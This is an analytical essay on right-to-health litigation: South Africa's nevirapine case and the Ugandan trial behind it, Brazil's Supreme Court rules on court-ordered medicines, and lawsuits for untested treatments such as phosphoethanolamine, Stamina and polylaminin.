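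Botha had also ordered the health ministers to report under oath, by the end of March 2002, on what they had done and planned to do. The Constitutional Court dropped this requirement because the government "has always respected and executed orders of this Court". But ESCR-Net's *Minister of Health v Treatment Action Campaign (TAC)* reports that campaigners had to keep up the pressure in some provinces and brought contempt proceedings against one. The government's conduct during the appeal had also given some reason to doubt it would comply. Botha had ordered it to start supplying the drug while the appeal was pending, and it tried without success to have that order suspended. aidsmap's *South African Court rules comprehensively in favour of TAC* (2002) reports that in April the government promised to extend the programme but put off a final decision on universal access until December.

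### The facts the result depended on

The judgment contains some broad language about waiting, but most of its reasoning depends on the facts of the case. With different facts, the government would have had a much better defence.

| Fact in 2002 | If it had been otherwise |
|---|---|
| The regulator had approved nevirapine for use at birth. | The judges would have had no official finding to rely on and would have had to assess the trial data themselves. |
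| The drug was free, and cheap in any case. | Supplying it would have taken money from other patients, a choice the Court preferred to leave to officials. |
| Mother and baby each took a single dose. | The known harms of long-term use would have been relevant. |
| The drug could only help around the time of birth, and an infected child would probably die. | Patients could have waited for the results and taken the drug later. |
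| Many clinics outside the sites already tested and counselled women. | An order to supply the drug would have meant building those services first. |
| Wider supply did not disturb the research. | The government could have argued that later patients would pay for access now. |
| The government had set no date for extending supply. | A plan with dates and exceptions, like the Western Cape's, would probably have survived. |

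The regulator's approval mattered most, because the Court relied on it as evidence of both safety and efficacy. The trial behind that approval was already in dispute by the time of the judgment.

### The Ugandan trial and its records

The trial, HIVNET 012, compared nevirapine with a short course of an older drug, zidovudine (AZT). Researchers in Kampala assigned 313 mothers to each drug at random. They had also planned a placebo group, but dropped it after enrolling only 19 women, when a study in Thailand showed that a short course of zidovudine worked. Jackson, Musoke, Fleming and colleagues (2003), in *Intrapartum and neonatal single-dose nevirapine compared with zidovudine*, reported the share of babies with HIV at each age.

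| Age of baby | Zidovudine | Nevirapine |
|---|---|---|
| Birth | 10.3% | 8.1% |
| 6–8 weeks | 20.0% | 11.8% |
| 14–16 weeks | 22.1% | 13.5% |
| 18 months | 25.8% | 15.7% |

These results largely vindicated the Court on efficacy. Almost all the babies were breastfed, for a median of nine months, yet the gap in infection rates between the groups did not close. It was 8.2 percentage points at 6–8 weeks and 10.1 points at 18 months. Government witnesses had told the High Court that the drug probably cut infections by about a third at six weeks and that much of the gain was lost by 24 months. TAC's experts had claimed a 50% reduction. In the trial, the reduction at 18 months was 41%, with a margin of error from 16% to 59%. The trial compared nevirapine with another drug, whereas most women outside the pilot sites were getting nothing, so the benefit to them may have been larger.

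In 2001 Boehringer Ingelheim decided to ask the FDA to approve nevirapine for use at birth, with the HIVNET 012 trial as its evidence. The FDA would inspect the trial, so the US agency that had sponsored it hired a contractor to check the records first. The Institute of Medicine's *Review of the HIVNET 012 Perinatal HIV Prevention Study* (2005) recounts that the auditors visited Kampala in February 2002 and reported on 8 March. They verified the babies' HIV tests, but they found procedural irregularities and problems with how researchers had defined and reported serious side effects, and raised the possibility that some deaths had gone unrecorded. In March, according to Health-e's *Nevirapine results delay* (2002), the company decided to withdraw its American application.

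All this happened before the Constitutional Court heard the appeal in May. HIVAN's *Five Critical Statements on the Safety and Efficacy of Nevirapine* (2002) documents that the World Health Organization and the UN's AIDS programme continued to support the drug. But the Court's statement in July 2002 that safety and efficacy "have been established" was stronger than the records then justified, and the judges did not discuss the audit.

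A year later, on 30 July 2003, the South African regulator, the Medicines Control Council, announced that the Ugandan trial "no longer meets regulatory requirements", according to The Scientist's *MCC drug decision to be debated*. About 80,000 South African mothers had taken the drug by then. The council gave the company 90 days to produce new data or lose the approval. It denied acting for the government, which critics accused of wanting an excuse to avoid a national AIDS plan. In September it extended the deadline because of new information. Clayden (2003), in *South Africa delays deregistering nevirapine*, reports that the council now wanted data on nevirapine in combination with other drugs.

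The Court had declared a duty to provide "appropriate treatment" to reduce transmission, and nevirapine was only the current means of doing so. That duty would have remained if the drug's approval had lapsed. The Mail & Guardian, a South African newspaper, pointed out that without nevirapine the government would have had to find other drugs to comply with the ruling. The government could change its policy by replacing the drug, but it still had to act to prevent infections.

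In 2005 a committee of the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government, settled most of the dispute about the trial. It compared the original records of 49 infants with the trial's database and found that every death and hospital admission had been entered correctly. Some less serious side effects were missing, but the committee saw no sign that this had favoured either drug. It called the findings on efficacy "sound and fully supportable by the data". It was more cautious about the safety findings because the researchers had mostly counted a side effect as serious if it put the patient in hospital, so the rates might not apply in countries where doctors admit patients more readily.

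Despite gaps in its safety data, the trial was big enough for the Court's decision. Compared with zidovudine, nevirapine prevented about ten infections for every hundred mothers. Waiting would have been the better choice only if a single dose did comparable harm to about one mother or baby in ten. Harm that common would have appeared about 30 times among the 313 pairs assigned nevirapine. Even if nevirapine prevented only 3.5 infections per hundred mothers, the low end of the margin of error, equally common harm would have appeared about 11 times. The trial could easily have missed a rare harm, but a rare harm could not have outweighed the benefit.

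### Resistance and better regimens

The government's concern about resistance has held up better than its other reasons. In HIVNET 012, nevirapine-resistant virus appeared only in mothers who had taken nevirapine. *Reuse of single-dose nevirapine in subsequent pregnancies* (Walter, Kuhn and colleagues, 2008) treats it as established that the single dose selects for resistant virus in mothers. *Efficacy of Short-Course AZT Plus 3TC to Reduce Nevirapine Resistance* (McIntyre, Hopley and colleagues, 2009) found that resistance was much less common when mothers also took two other drugs for a few days. The Institute of Medicine's committee did not examine resistance because its sponsor withdrew the question, which went beyond the trial itself.

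How much resistance matters depends on what treatment the mother can get later. In 2001 a government witness told the High Court that a developing country could not afford the standard combination of three drugs, so few women in public hospitals had any treatment that resistance could make less effective. As treatment became available, resistance did more harm, especially to a woman who started on a similar drug soon after giving birth, while the resistant virus was still common in her body. The Court weighed the risk reasonably in 2002, but if the judges had made the policy permanent, it would have been out of date within a few years.

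In 2003, a commentary on the trial's 18-month results, quoted in HIV i-Base's *Eighteen-month findings of HIVNET 012*, was already arguing that more effective treatment should replace preventive regimens of one or two drugs. Uganda, where the trial took place, has since made that change. *Effects of the Pratt pouch model of dispensing nevirapine prophylaxis* reports that more than 90% of pregnant women there can get antiretroviral drugs and that about 2.9% of babies exposed to HIV become infected, including through breastfeeding. In the trial's nevirapine group, 15.7% became infected. Babies still receive nevirapine, but for their first six weeks rather than as a single dose. If South Africa had kept the drug at 18 sites until the best regimen was known, it would have been waiting for a treatment that did not yet exist.

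### What the delay cost

Chigwedere and colleagues (2008) estimated the harm done by South Africa's slow response to AIDS between 2000 and 2005 by comparing the number of people who received antiretroviral drugs with the number who could reasonably have received them. *The adequacy of policy responses to the treatment needs of South Africans* reports their conclusion that more than 330,000 people died for lack of a timely treatment programme and 35,000 babies were born with HIV because the state did not provide nevirapine. The babies were about a tenth of these people but accounted for 1.6 million of the 3.8 million years of life lost, or about 46 years each.

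These figures depend on a judgment about what was feasible, and the pilot-site policy accounts for only part of them. The adult deaths came from the lack of treatment, which was not at issue in the case. The period they cover starts more than a year before the regulator approved nevirapine for use at birth and ends more than three years after the Court lifted the restrictions. But even if the policy caused only a tenth of the estimated infections in babies, that would still be 3,500 children.

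## Brazil's individual right to medicine and the rules its Supreme Court added

In South Africa, the judges examined a whole programme and ordered the government to extend it. In Brazil, usually one patient sues for one drug. If she wins, the government has to supply it only to her, and the next patient with the same disease has to bring her own suit. Brazilians now file several hundred thousand health suits a year. Since 2010, Brazil's Supreme Court (STF) has gradually made suits for medicines harder to win without good evidence.

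### A right that one person can enforce

Under article 196 of the 1988 constitution, the state must guarantee the right to health through social and economic policies that reduce disease and give "universal and equal access" to health services. Some lawyers emphasize the right and conclude that a sick person can ask a judge for the treatment she needs. Others emphasize the policies and conclude that the state owes her a fair health system, so she can complain only when that system is missing or leaves her out. Unlike South Africa's constitution, article 196 doesn't mention available resources. Government lawyers have instead argued for a limit called the "reserve of the possible", under which people can demand only what the state can reasonably afford.

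In the 1990s, lawsuits by people with HIV made the individual reading dominant. The patients sought antiretroviral drugs, which were turning a fatal infection into a manageable one, and judges increasingly ordered the state to supply them. In 1996 Congress passed a law giving free HIV drugs to everyone who needed them. In 2000 the STF upheld an order requiring a city and a state to supply HIV drugs to a poor patient, and Justice Celso de Mello wrote that officials could not treat article 196 as an empty promise.

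These early claimants had a strong case on the evidence as well as the law, because the drugs clearly worked and no other treatment did. Later claimants used the same legal reasoning for drugs with much weaker evidence, including phosphoethanolamine, a supposed cancer treatment that nobody had properly tested.

### How a typical suit runs

A doctor prescribes a drug, and the patient requests it from the SUS, the public health system. Officials refuse because the drug isn't on the system's lists, or is listed but out of stock, so the patient looks for a lawyer. *Changes brought by Theme 1234 to Health Judicialization* (Villas-Bôas and Cunha Júnior, 2024) reports that in Bahia, public defenders, whom the state pays to represent people who cannot afford a lawyer, brought 58.2% of the suits. Until 2024 the patient could sue the municipality, the state, the federal government or all of them, because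 the Supreme Court (STF) had held that they shared the duty to provide care.

The lawyer usually asks for an interim order immediately, with the prescription and a medical report as the main evidence. If the judge agrees, they set the government a deadline, often with a daily fine for missing it. If the government still does nothing, the judge can freeze money in its accounts to pay for the drug. Courts in Bahia froze more than R$30 million in 2023, when court-ordered medicines cost the state about R$371 million.

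The full hearing comes much later. The National Council of Justice (CNJ), which oversees the administration of Brazil's courts, studied these suits with the UN Development Programme. CNJ's *Diagnóstico da Judicialização da Saúde Pública e Suplementar* (2025) reports that public health cases take an average of 293 days to reach judgment in state courts and 371 in federal ones. A patient with an interim order may therefore have taken the drug for most of a year before the judge fully examines whether she was entitled to it, and a ruling against her cannot undo the doses she has taken.

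Settlements are rare. In 17 states, the parties settle fewer than 1% of public health suits. The CNJ says this is partly because a claimant who already has the drug gains little from settling. It also suspects that insurers, and to a lesser extent public bodies, find it cheaper to refuse and wait, because many people give up instead of suing.

### How many people sue

In *Judicialização da saúde no Brasil* (2025), the lawyers Rabelo and Gatti used CNJ data to show that new health suits rose 93%, from 344,200 in 2020 to 663,864 in 2024. The CNJ has since revised the counts slightly upwards. The newest yearly table, in the CNJ's *Fonajus Itinerante* (2026), separates suits about the public system from those about private health plans, but the two columns don't add up exactly to the total because of how the CNJ classifies cases.

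| Year | Public health | Private plans | All new health suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 204,947 | 140,906 | 350,918 |
| 2021 | 251,314 | 147,589 | 405,234 |
| 2022 | 290,344 | 170,771 | 470,302 |
| 2023 | 335,586 | 230,404 | 575,910 |
| 2024 | 376,990 | 301,624 | 688,529 |
| 2025 | 353,822 | 318,916 | 682,351 |

Lawsuits about private plans more than doubled between 2020 and 2024, while those about the public system (SUS) rose by 84%. By September 2026, new suits against private plans outnumbered those against the SUS, according to *Planos de saúde superam SUS em número de novas ações na Justiça* (Coimbra, 2026). An expert quoted there cautioned that the number of suits alone doesn't prove that insurers are refusing more often.

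The share of these people who want medicines is less certain. The newspaper Correio Braziliense (2026) put medicines at about 20% of the more than 900,000 health suits then pending, ahead of consultations, surgery and intensive-care beds. But when CNJ researchers used an AI model to read the files of 1,472 public health suits, 74% asked for a medicine. They had compared the model's answers with their own reading of a smaller set of files. The gap probably comes from the official subject codes, which the CNJ considers too vague. It has recommended that courts record which drug each claimant wants and whether the SUS already covers it.

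Many claimants sue for something that the government has already agreed to provide. Interfarma, an association of drug companies, analysed court decisions from January 2022 to April 2025 and found that Conitec, which advises the SUS on coverage, had already approved 57.5% of the medicines involved (Collucci, 2026, *Mais da metade dos medicamentos pedidos na Justiça*). Drug companies benefit from blaming slow delivery instead of high prices, but the CNJ's figures are similar. In its sample, 51.3% of suits were for medicines or treatments that the SUS did not offer, so nearly half were for ones that it did. The difference between the two findings may come from drugs that Conitec has approved but the SUS has not yet begun to supply. Stricter rules on evidence will not reduce these patients' need to sue, because the strength of the evidence is not the problem.

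### The Supreme Court starts to ask for evidence

In April and May 2009 the STF held a public hearing on health litigation, where people with experience of the SUS spoke about the scientific, financial and legal issues. The CNJ then set up a working group and, in 2010, a permanent forum to monitor health suits and propose improvements.

In March 2010, the STF applied what it had learned to STA 175. The federal government wanted to suspend an order to supply miglustat, at about R$52,000 a month, to a young woman with Niemann-Pick type C, a rare disease that destroys the nervous system. Justice Gilmar Mendes refused, and the full Court agreed. But he also set out how judges should approach such claims.

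A judge should first check whether an SUS policy already covers the treatment. If not, the judge has to find out why. If the SUS offers a different treatment, the judge should normally prefer it unless the patient shows that it doesn't work for her. If the SUS offers nothing, the judge has to distinguish experimental treatments, which the state cannot be made to provide, from new ones that have been proven elsewhere but that the SUS has not yet assessed. Claims for these new treatments could succeed after a proper review of the evidence.

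STA 175 gave judges better questions to ask, but they could still accept a prescription as sufficient evidence. In 2018 the Superior Court of Justice (STJ), the highest court on ordinary federal law, set stricter conditions for drugs outside the SUS lists. The patient needed a reasoned medical report, had to be unable to pay, and could ask only for a drug registered with Anvisa. But under this rule, known as Theme 106, the patient's own doctor could write the report, and no one had to submit clinical trial evidence.

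### Unregistered drugs and unreasonable delay

When the same legal question keeps coming up in lower courts, the STF can choose one appeal, give the question a "theme" number and issue an answer that other judges must follow. Theme 500, decided in May 2019, dealt with drugs that Anvisa had not registered. The STF kept the bar on experimental drugs. For other unregistered drugs, the answer is normally no as well, but judges can make an exception if Anvisa has taken unreasonably long to decide on an application. The patient must then meet three conditions:

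1. Somebody has applied to register the drug in Brazil. This does not apply to orphan drugs for rare and ultra-rare diseases.
2. A respected regulator abroad has registered it.
3. No registered drug in Brazil can take its place.

The delay counts as unreasonable when Anvisa misses its deadline under a 2016 law, which is 120 days for priority applications and 365 for ordinary ones, with a possible extension of a third. A Brazilian judge can therefore check the date of the application, whereas the South African judges had to work out for themselves whether the government had waited too long.

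When Anvisa is late in deciding on a drug, the STF lets judges order the drug for a patient only if another country's regulator has found that it works. The STF does not require an application to Anvisa for rare-disease drugs, because a company may never apply in a country where it expects few customers, and without an application Anvisa could never be late. Patients have to sue the federal government, since Anvisa is a federal agency and a city cannot speed up its decisions.

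In a separate ruling, Theme 1161, the STF held that the state can also be required to supply drugs that Anvisa has not registered but allows people to import, if the patient needs them, cannot afford them and has no substitute on the SUS lists.

### Registered drugs that the SUS does not fund

Theme 6 covers the more common case of a drug that is legal to sell in Brazil but not on any SUS list. It began with a woman in Rio Grande do Norte who wanted sildenafil for high blood pressure in the lungs. The STF agreed to hear the question in 2007, decided in 2020 that the state would have to pay only in exceptional cases, and defined those cases on 26 September 2024. Under the final rule, judges cannot order the supply of an unlisted drug, whatever its price, unless the patient meets all of these conditions.

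| Condition | What the patient has to prove |
|---|---|
| Refusal | Officials have already refused to supply the drug. |
| Conitec's position | Conitec unlawfully decided against funding the drug, nobody has asked Conitec to consider it, or Conitec has missed its deadline. |
| No substitute | No drug on the SUS lists or in its treatment protocols can replace it. |
| Scientific evidence | The drug's efficacy, accuracy, effectiveness and safety have the support of randomised trials, systematic reviews or meta-analyses. |
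| Clinical need | The patient cannot do without the drug, according to a reasoned medical report that describes the treatments already tried. |
| Lack of means | The patient cannot afford the drug. |

Conitec has 180 days to assess a drug and can extend this by 90. If it has rejected the drug within that period, the patient must show that the decision was unlawful, for example because Conitec broke its own procedure. Judges may not reconsider whether Conitec was right about the drug's value.

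A drug that Conitec has turned down is hard to win in court, but one that nobody has submitted meets the condition automatically. A company that expects a rejection may therefore do better by not applying. The STF partly dealt with this by telling judges who grant a drug to notify the authorities, who can then consider covering it for everyone.

The evidence condition makes the biggest difference to most patients. A meta-analysis combines the results of several trials, and a systematic review gathers all the relevant studies by a method fixed in advance. Weaker evidence does not count, so a patient cannot rely on a doctor's experience, a series of successful cases or a trial without a comparison group. Figueiredo, Castro and Paes-Sousa (2026) point out in *Constitutional claim and the assimilation of recent Supreme Court jurisprudence* that the STJ's earlier rule did not expressly require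 either this kind of evidence or a prior refusal.

The patient can also struggle to prove that there is no substitute. TRF3's *Monitoramento em Direito da Saúde* (2026), a bulletin from the federal appeals court for São Paulo and Mato Grosso do Sul, summarises guidance for judges on cancer drugs, which account for more than half the cases in the region's specialised health units. Under this guidance, if a patient's private doctor prescribes a drug outside the public cancer centres, the judge should presume that officials were right to refuse it. She can overcome the presumption by showing that the official protocol is unsuitable for her cancer, or that the public centre's own doctors have run out of options. The new drug should also be substantially better than what the SUS offers, though there is no fixed rule for how much better.

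### Advice for judges

Most judges have no medical training, and in an urgent case they used to hear mainly from the patient's doctor. In 2016 the CNJ told courts to set up technical support units, called NatJus, staffed by health professionals. A judge sends the unit the patient's documents and a clinical question. The unit checks the published research and the treatments already available on the SUS, and replies with a technical note on whether the drug is likely to help. Since the end of 2018, a national service has been available around the clock to judges with urgent requests. By spring 2026 the national database held more than 440,000 notes.

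The CNJ's older guidance, which CNJ (2025) set out to revise, only recommended that judges get a note from a NatJus unit before an interim order "whenever possible". Under Theme 6, a judge deciding on an unlisted drug must consult NatJus where it is available, or someone else with the relevant expertise, and cannot rely only on the documents the patient submits. A higher court can annul a decision that ignores this duty. Correio Braziliense (2025) reported in September that the number of notes had risen by 40%.

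A note is a preliminary answer about one patient, and its quality depends on how much time and information the unit has. The judge must consult the unit but need not agree with it. Judges who handle cases against the government told the CNJ's researchers that the notes helped them tell proven treatments from experimental ones. Others disliked having their discretion limited. Some appeal courts had overturned rulings that relied on the notes, complaining that NatJus was becoming a "third instance", or extra court.

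### Who pays and where to sue

In Theme 1234, ten days before it settled Theme 6, the STF approved an agreement among the federal government, states and municipalities on who should pay for unlisted drugs. Previously, a patient could sue any level of government, so a small town might have to pay for a drug that cost more than its whole pharmacy budget, then spend years trying to get the money back. Now the drug's yearly cost, measured in minimum wages, determines which court hears the case and which level of government pays.

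| Yearly cost in 2024 | Court | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| At least 210 minimum wages (about R$296,500, or US$52,000) | Federal | The federal government |
| 7 to 210 minimum wages | State | The state or municipality, which gets 65% back from the federal government |
| Under 7 minimum wages (about R$9,900) | State | The state |

For some older suits over cancer drugs, the refund is 80%. The cost is based on the maximum price that a federal pricing body lets companies charge the government, not on the pharmacy price. *Everything you need to know* (2025), a guide by the law firm Machado Meyer, explains that the agreement also provides for a single national platform for requests, where patients could follow their cases and officials could settle some without a lawsuit. In February 2026 the CNJ was still waiting for the governments to agree on how the platform should run.

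The STF then turned both rulings into binding precedents, which public officials as well as judges must follow. Binding precedent 60 makes the agreements under Theme 1234 mandatory for requests and lawsuits, and binding precedent 61 does the same for the conditions in Theme 6. If a judge ignores either, the losing side can complain to the STF without going through the usual appeals.

### Private insurance

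Private health plans in Brazil must cover the treatments on a list kept by the federal insurance regulator, ANS. In 2022 Congress passed a law that made them cover some treatments outside the list, and insurers challenged it. In September 2025 the STF upheld the law in ADI 7265, but limited coverage outside the list to cases that meet five conditions. The patient's doctor must have prescribed the treatment. The ANS must not have rejected it or still be considering it. There must be no suitable alternative on the list, good scientific evidence must support the treatment, and Anvisa must have registered it. As in Theme 6, the judge must seek technical advice.

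A patient who sues the SUS can win because Conitec has taken too long to review a treatment, while a patient who sues an insurer can lose because the ANS has not finished its review. However, an insured patient does not have to be poor to win.

Before this ruling, judges in private insurance cases usually had no access to NatJus. They relied on the patient's doctor and on earlier STJ rulings that favoured consumers. In state courts, patients won 87% of final judgments between September 2024 and July 2025. Those earlier rulings still strongly influence judges. In April 2026 an STJ panel cited the five conditions but ordered a plan to pay for robotic cancer surgery, holding that the kind of list the ANS kept did not matter in cancer treatment.

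### Do the rules protect patients or shut them out?

Supporters of the new rules want the SUS's money and attention to reach everyone who depends on it. At the ceremony for the 2024 agreement, the health minister, Nísia Trindade, argued that the right to health must be sustainable so that the whole population benefits (Richter, 2024, *Supreme Court reaches agreement on funding for high-cost medicines*). In Minas Gerais, the amount the state set aside for court-ordered health care rose by 550% between 2019 and 2024, when it reached 9% of the state's health budget, according to Figueiredo and colleagues.

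Uneven rulings across states gave the STF another reason to act. The CNJ found that state judges in Pará granted almost every request for an interim order in public health cases, while those in Acre granted about 30%. Differences between patients cannot plausibly explain so large a gap, and the CNJ points to the habits of local courts, how well lawyers are organised and how well the health service works. A common list of conditions should narrow the gap. It also protects claimants, who can lose time and health on a drug that does not help them.

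Critics object most to the burden of proof. Rabelo and Gatti argue that a patient, who is often ill and short of time, can hardly analyse Conitec's whole file to show that its decision was unlawful. Their complaint is weaker for facts about the patient herself, since she is well placed to prove that officials refused her, that other treatments failed or that she has little money. It is fair for whether a drug works and whether Conitec followed the law, because these questions are the same for every patient with the disease, yet each patient has to prove the answers again. NatJus does part of this work by finding clinical trials that the patient could not. When the trials exist, a patient with a competent lawyer should be able to meet the burden.

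For patients with rare diseases, the trials may not exist, because too few people have the disease to fill a large study. Regulators sometimes register drugs for these diseases on the basis of smaller or uncontrolled studies, so a patient may lose a lawsuit for a drug that Anvisa itself considers effective. Theme 6, unlike Theme 500, makes no allowance for rare diseases. An association of people with cystic fibrosis, along with federal and state public defenders, asked the STF to clarify the ruling.

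Money makes the disagreement sharper. Correio do Povo's *Judicialização da saúde mobiliza R$ 2 bilhões em medicamentos de alto impacto* reports R$823 million in court-ordered spending on rare-disease medicines. The STF could have asked for the best evidence practicable for the disease. That would be fairer to patients with rare diseases, but companies would have less reason to run a proper trial where one is possible, and judges would have to decide what counts as practicable.

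Villas-Bôas, a federal public defender, and Cunha Júnior, a federal judge, are more worried about access to lawyers. Theme 1234 sends suits over the most expensive drugs to the federal courts, where poor patients depend on federal public defenders, who have no offices in much of the country. In Bahia, the federal defenders had brought only about 8% of the suits, against 50.2% for the state defenders. A patient in a small town may therefore have a good claim but no lawyer to bring it. Villas-Bôas and Cunha Júnior also point to the defenders' large share of cases as evidence against the common belief that health litigation mostly serves the wealthy.

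Congress has started to resist the Court's rules. One deputy introduced a bill, PLP 168/2024, to relax the conditions for unlisted drugs. An April 2026 law requires SUS treatment protocols to include immunotherapy for cancers in which it works better than the usual options or is less toxic. Immunotherapy drugs such as pembrolizumab are among the drugs patients most often sue for, and the federal appeals court in São Paulo expects the new law to give them another argument.

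### What has changed since 2024

New public health suits fell by 6% in 2025, the first fall in the CNJ's series. Suits against private plans rose by 6%, so the total barely moved. At the end of the year, 895,368 health suits were pending, 495,685 of them about public health, according to TRF3's *Relatório Anual de Atividades (2025)* (2026).

Patients still win most cases. The CNJ compared state court decisions in public health cases from September 2024 to July 2025 with those from the same months a year earlier.

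| Public health cases in state courts | Sept 2023 – July 2024 | Sept 2024 – July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interim orders granted | About 78% | About 73% |
| Final judgments for the patient | About 88% | About 84% |

The figures probably understate the effect of the rules on unlisted drugs. Judgment came an average of 293 days after filing, so many of the final judgments concerned suits patients filed before the rulings. The figures also include suits for hospital beds, surgery and drugs that the SUS already covers, none of which have to meet the conditions in Theme 6.

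Preliminary figures from the Minas Gerais health department, cited by Figueiredo and colleagues, suggest a much larger change. Between 2024 and 2025, interim orders in suits against the state fell by 29% and successful judgments fell by 34%. In suits for medicines and special diets, they fell by 55% and 53%. Some of this drop may reflect patients suing in federal court instead, because Theme 1234 moved claims for expensive drugs there. The federal courts in São Paulo and Mato Grosso do Sul received more health suits each month in 2025 than in 2024, even though new health suits in the state of São Paulo as a whole fell by 11%.

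The federal government has reported savings too. Justiça em Foco's *AGU evita R$ 1,6 bilhão em despesas e garante critério técnico* (2026) credits the government's lawyers with avoiding R$1.6 billion in spending. That figure could include both money saved on useless drugs and money saved by refusing drugs to patients they would have helped. Separating the two would require following the patients who lost their cases.

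Some judges have been slow to adopt the rules. In 2025 the government of Minas Gerais complained to the STF 22 times about rulings it considered contrary to the binding precedents. In some of these rulings, judges accepted a prescription as sufficient proof, and in others they went against Conitec's advice or ignored the official price limit. Judges also continued to apply the STJ's older, looser conditions to suits filed after the STF replaced them.

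Courts in Rio de Janeiro applied Themes 6 and 1234 to a request for special milk for a child with a cow's milk allergy. In November 2025 Justice Cristiano Zanin set that decision aside and ordered a new one, because the rules cover only medicines. Figueiredo and colleagues think the Supreme Court should extend the rules to foods, prostheses and other supplies, since a patient can still win these in court with little more than a prescription.

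## Court orders for treatments that had not been tested

Since 2019, Brazil's Supreme Court (STF) has told judges not to make the state supply experimental drugs. A few years earlier, about 13,000 people had sued to get synthetic phosphoethanolamine, the so-called "cancer pill", which nobody had tested in a proper human trial. At about the same time, Italian judges were ordering a public hospital to give patients stem-cell infusions that the country's medicines agency had stopped. In 2026, Brazilian judges have been deciding new requests for polylaminin, an experimental treatment for spinal injuries.

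### The cancer pill

Phosphoethanolamine occurs naturally in the body. Researchers at the University of São Paulo's campus in São Carlos began studying a synthetic version in the 1980s and had some early results in cells and animals. They also gave capsules to cancer patients without a structured trial or permission from the regulator, Anvisa. *Judicialização da esperança e regulação sanitária* (Carvalho, Barcelos and Tomelin, 2026) adds that the laboratory had no certificate to make medicines.

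In 2014 the university stopped handing out unregistered substances, and patients sued to keep getting the capsules. In October 2015 Justice Edson Fachin of the STF ruled in favor of one of them, and news coverage that year led thousands more to sue.

According to a study cited by Carvalho and colleagues, judges in São Carlos admitted that the evidence was inconclusive and that Anvisa had not registered the substance. They ordered it anyway, mainly because patients testified that they felt better and nobody had proved that it caused side effects. Both reasons were weak, because patients who had died or given up on the capsules were not in court to testify, and side effects are hard to prove when nobody is recording them. The judges had in effect put the burden of proof on the authorities, although drug law puts it on the manufacturer.

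The orders were also hard to obey. The health ministry's lawyers pointed out that there was no registered product and no authorised supplier. Chemists at the University of Campinas, who analysed the capsules for the federal government, found that phosphoethanolamine made up only about a third of the contents. Many Brazilian oncologists surveyed in 2017 had followed patients who took the capsules, but very few saw a relevant benefit. Most wanted doctors to use the substance only in trials.

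Congress then went further than the judges. Law 13.269 of April 2016 let anyone with a malignant tumour use phosphoethanolamine while studies were under way, if they had a medical report and signed a consent form. It also allowed people to make, prescribe and dispense the substance without registration. Anvisa, the National Cancer Institute and the federal government's own lawyers had all advised against it. The law lifted a ban on the substance but did not oblige the state to pay for it.

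The Brazilian Medical Association challenged the law in ADI 5501. The STF suspended the law in May 2016, about a month after it took effect, and struck it down in 2020. According to Carvalho and colleagues, the majority held that the right to health includes protection from unsafe treatment, so Congress could not exempt one substance from the evidence that every other drug needs. The justices also rejected the argument that a patient's informed consent was enough, because nobody could tell patients what the risks were. A minority that included Fachin would have kept the law for terminally ill patients.

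### What the São Paulo trial found

While the STF was considering the law, the state government of São Paulo paid for a trial that began at its cancer institute in July 2016. Doctors first gave the substance to ten patients to check that the dose was safe. They planned to treat 21 patients for each of ten types of cancer, and to add more only for the types in which enough tumours shrank. If every type had looked promising, the trial would have grown to 1,000 patients.

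The institute stopped enrolling in March 2017. By then 72 patients had taken the substance and doctors had reassessed 59 of them. Tumours had responded in only one of the 59, a patient with melanoma. The bowel cancer group had filled all 21 places with no responses.

The trial had no comparison group, but did not need one to answer this question, because advanced tumours rarely shrink much by themselves. It also had enough patients to rule out a drug that worked well. If the true response rate were 8%, a group of 59 would produce one response or none only about one time in twenty. The drug could still have a smaller effect, or work in one rare cancer, and the trial did not measure whether it prolonged life. Still, doctors learned more about the substance from eight months of organised treatment than from years of handing it out.

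### Stamina

Davide Vannoni, who taught psychology and had no medical training, founded the Stamina Foundation in Italy in 2009. His method was to take cells from bone marrow, treat them with chemicals that he said would turn them into nerve cells, and infuse them into people with incurable nerve diseases. From 2011 a public hospital in Brescia provided the infusions, relying on Italy's compassionate-use rules. In May 2012 the Italian Medicines Agency stopped the treatment after an inspection of the laboratory.

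Families sued, many on behalf of small children with fatal illnesses. Some judges ordered the hospital to resume the infusions and others refused, so a child's treatment depended partly on which court heard the case. In March 2013 the government tried to end the confusion with a decree that let patients who had already started finish their treatment but barred anyone else from beginning. Parliament confirmed the decree in May and set aside up to €3 million for a clinical trial.

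The trial never took place. The health ministry first asked a committee of experts to examine the method, and in 2013 they found that Vannoni's protocol did not adequately describe how to prepare the cells or show that they became nerve cells. They also thought the infusions might endanger patients. Vannoni went to court again, and in December 2013 an administrative court in Rome suspended the committee's appointment because some members had already criticised the method in public. The objection was reasonable, since people would not be reassured by a committee that had already made up its mind. The ministry appointed a second committee, which reached the same conclusion in October 2014.

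The decree left out patients who had not yet begun treatment. In *Durisotto v. Italy* (2014), the father of one of them complained to the European Court of Human Rights that the Italian courts had refused the infusions to his daughter, who had a degenerative brain disease, although other patients were still receiving them. The court rejected the application without a full hearing. It held that the refusal interfered with her private life, but that governments have wide discretion over experimental treatment and Italy's purpose was to protect health. It also held that an international court should not decide how much risk was acceptable for such patients. It found no discrimination, because the scientific value of the treatment was unproven and the Italian courts had given proper reasons.

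The Italian Constitutional Court came to a similar view in December 2014, in judgment 274. A judge in Taranto had asked whether it was unequal treatment to let some patients continue while turning others away. The Court accepted the decree's distinction because doctors have a reason not to interrupt a treatment that has begun, and that reason does not apply to patients who have not started. Vannoni accepted a suspended prison sentence in a plea deal in 2015.

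The ruling makes legal sense but is medically odd, because if the infusions were dangerous, the patients already receiving them needed protection most. The government let them continue because earlier court orders had created expectations that it was unwilling to disappoint.

### Polylaminin

Laminin is a protein that nerve fibres grow along. Tatiana Sampaio, a biologist at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, has spent more than twenty years studying polylaminin, a form in which the laminin molecules join together. Surgeons inject polylaminin into the damaged spinal cord, hoping that the broken connections will regrow.

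After good results in rats, Sampaio's team treated eight people between 2016 and 2021, all with injuries that doctors had classed as complete. All eight were also having surgery to relieve pressure on the spinal cord. *Testes clínicos fase 1 da polilaminina começam este mês* (Freire, 2026) reports that three died of their injuries and the other five recovered some movement. JOTA's opinion article *Polilaminina* (2026) puts the rate of spontaneous recovery from complete injuries at 0% to 15%.

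If 15% of such patients improve without treatment, the chance that five or more of eight would do so is about 0.3%. If 30% do, the chance is about 6%. Which rate applies depends on what counts as recovery and on how reliable the first diagnosis was, since doctors can mistake a partial injury for a complete one in the first days after an accident. These results justified a trial but could not replace it. Jornal de Brasília's *Estudo da polilaminina mostra que ainda não há conclusões sobre eficácia* (2026) reports that a published article on the treatment includes the same reservation.

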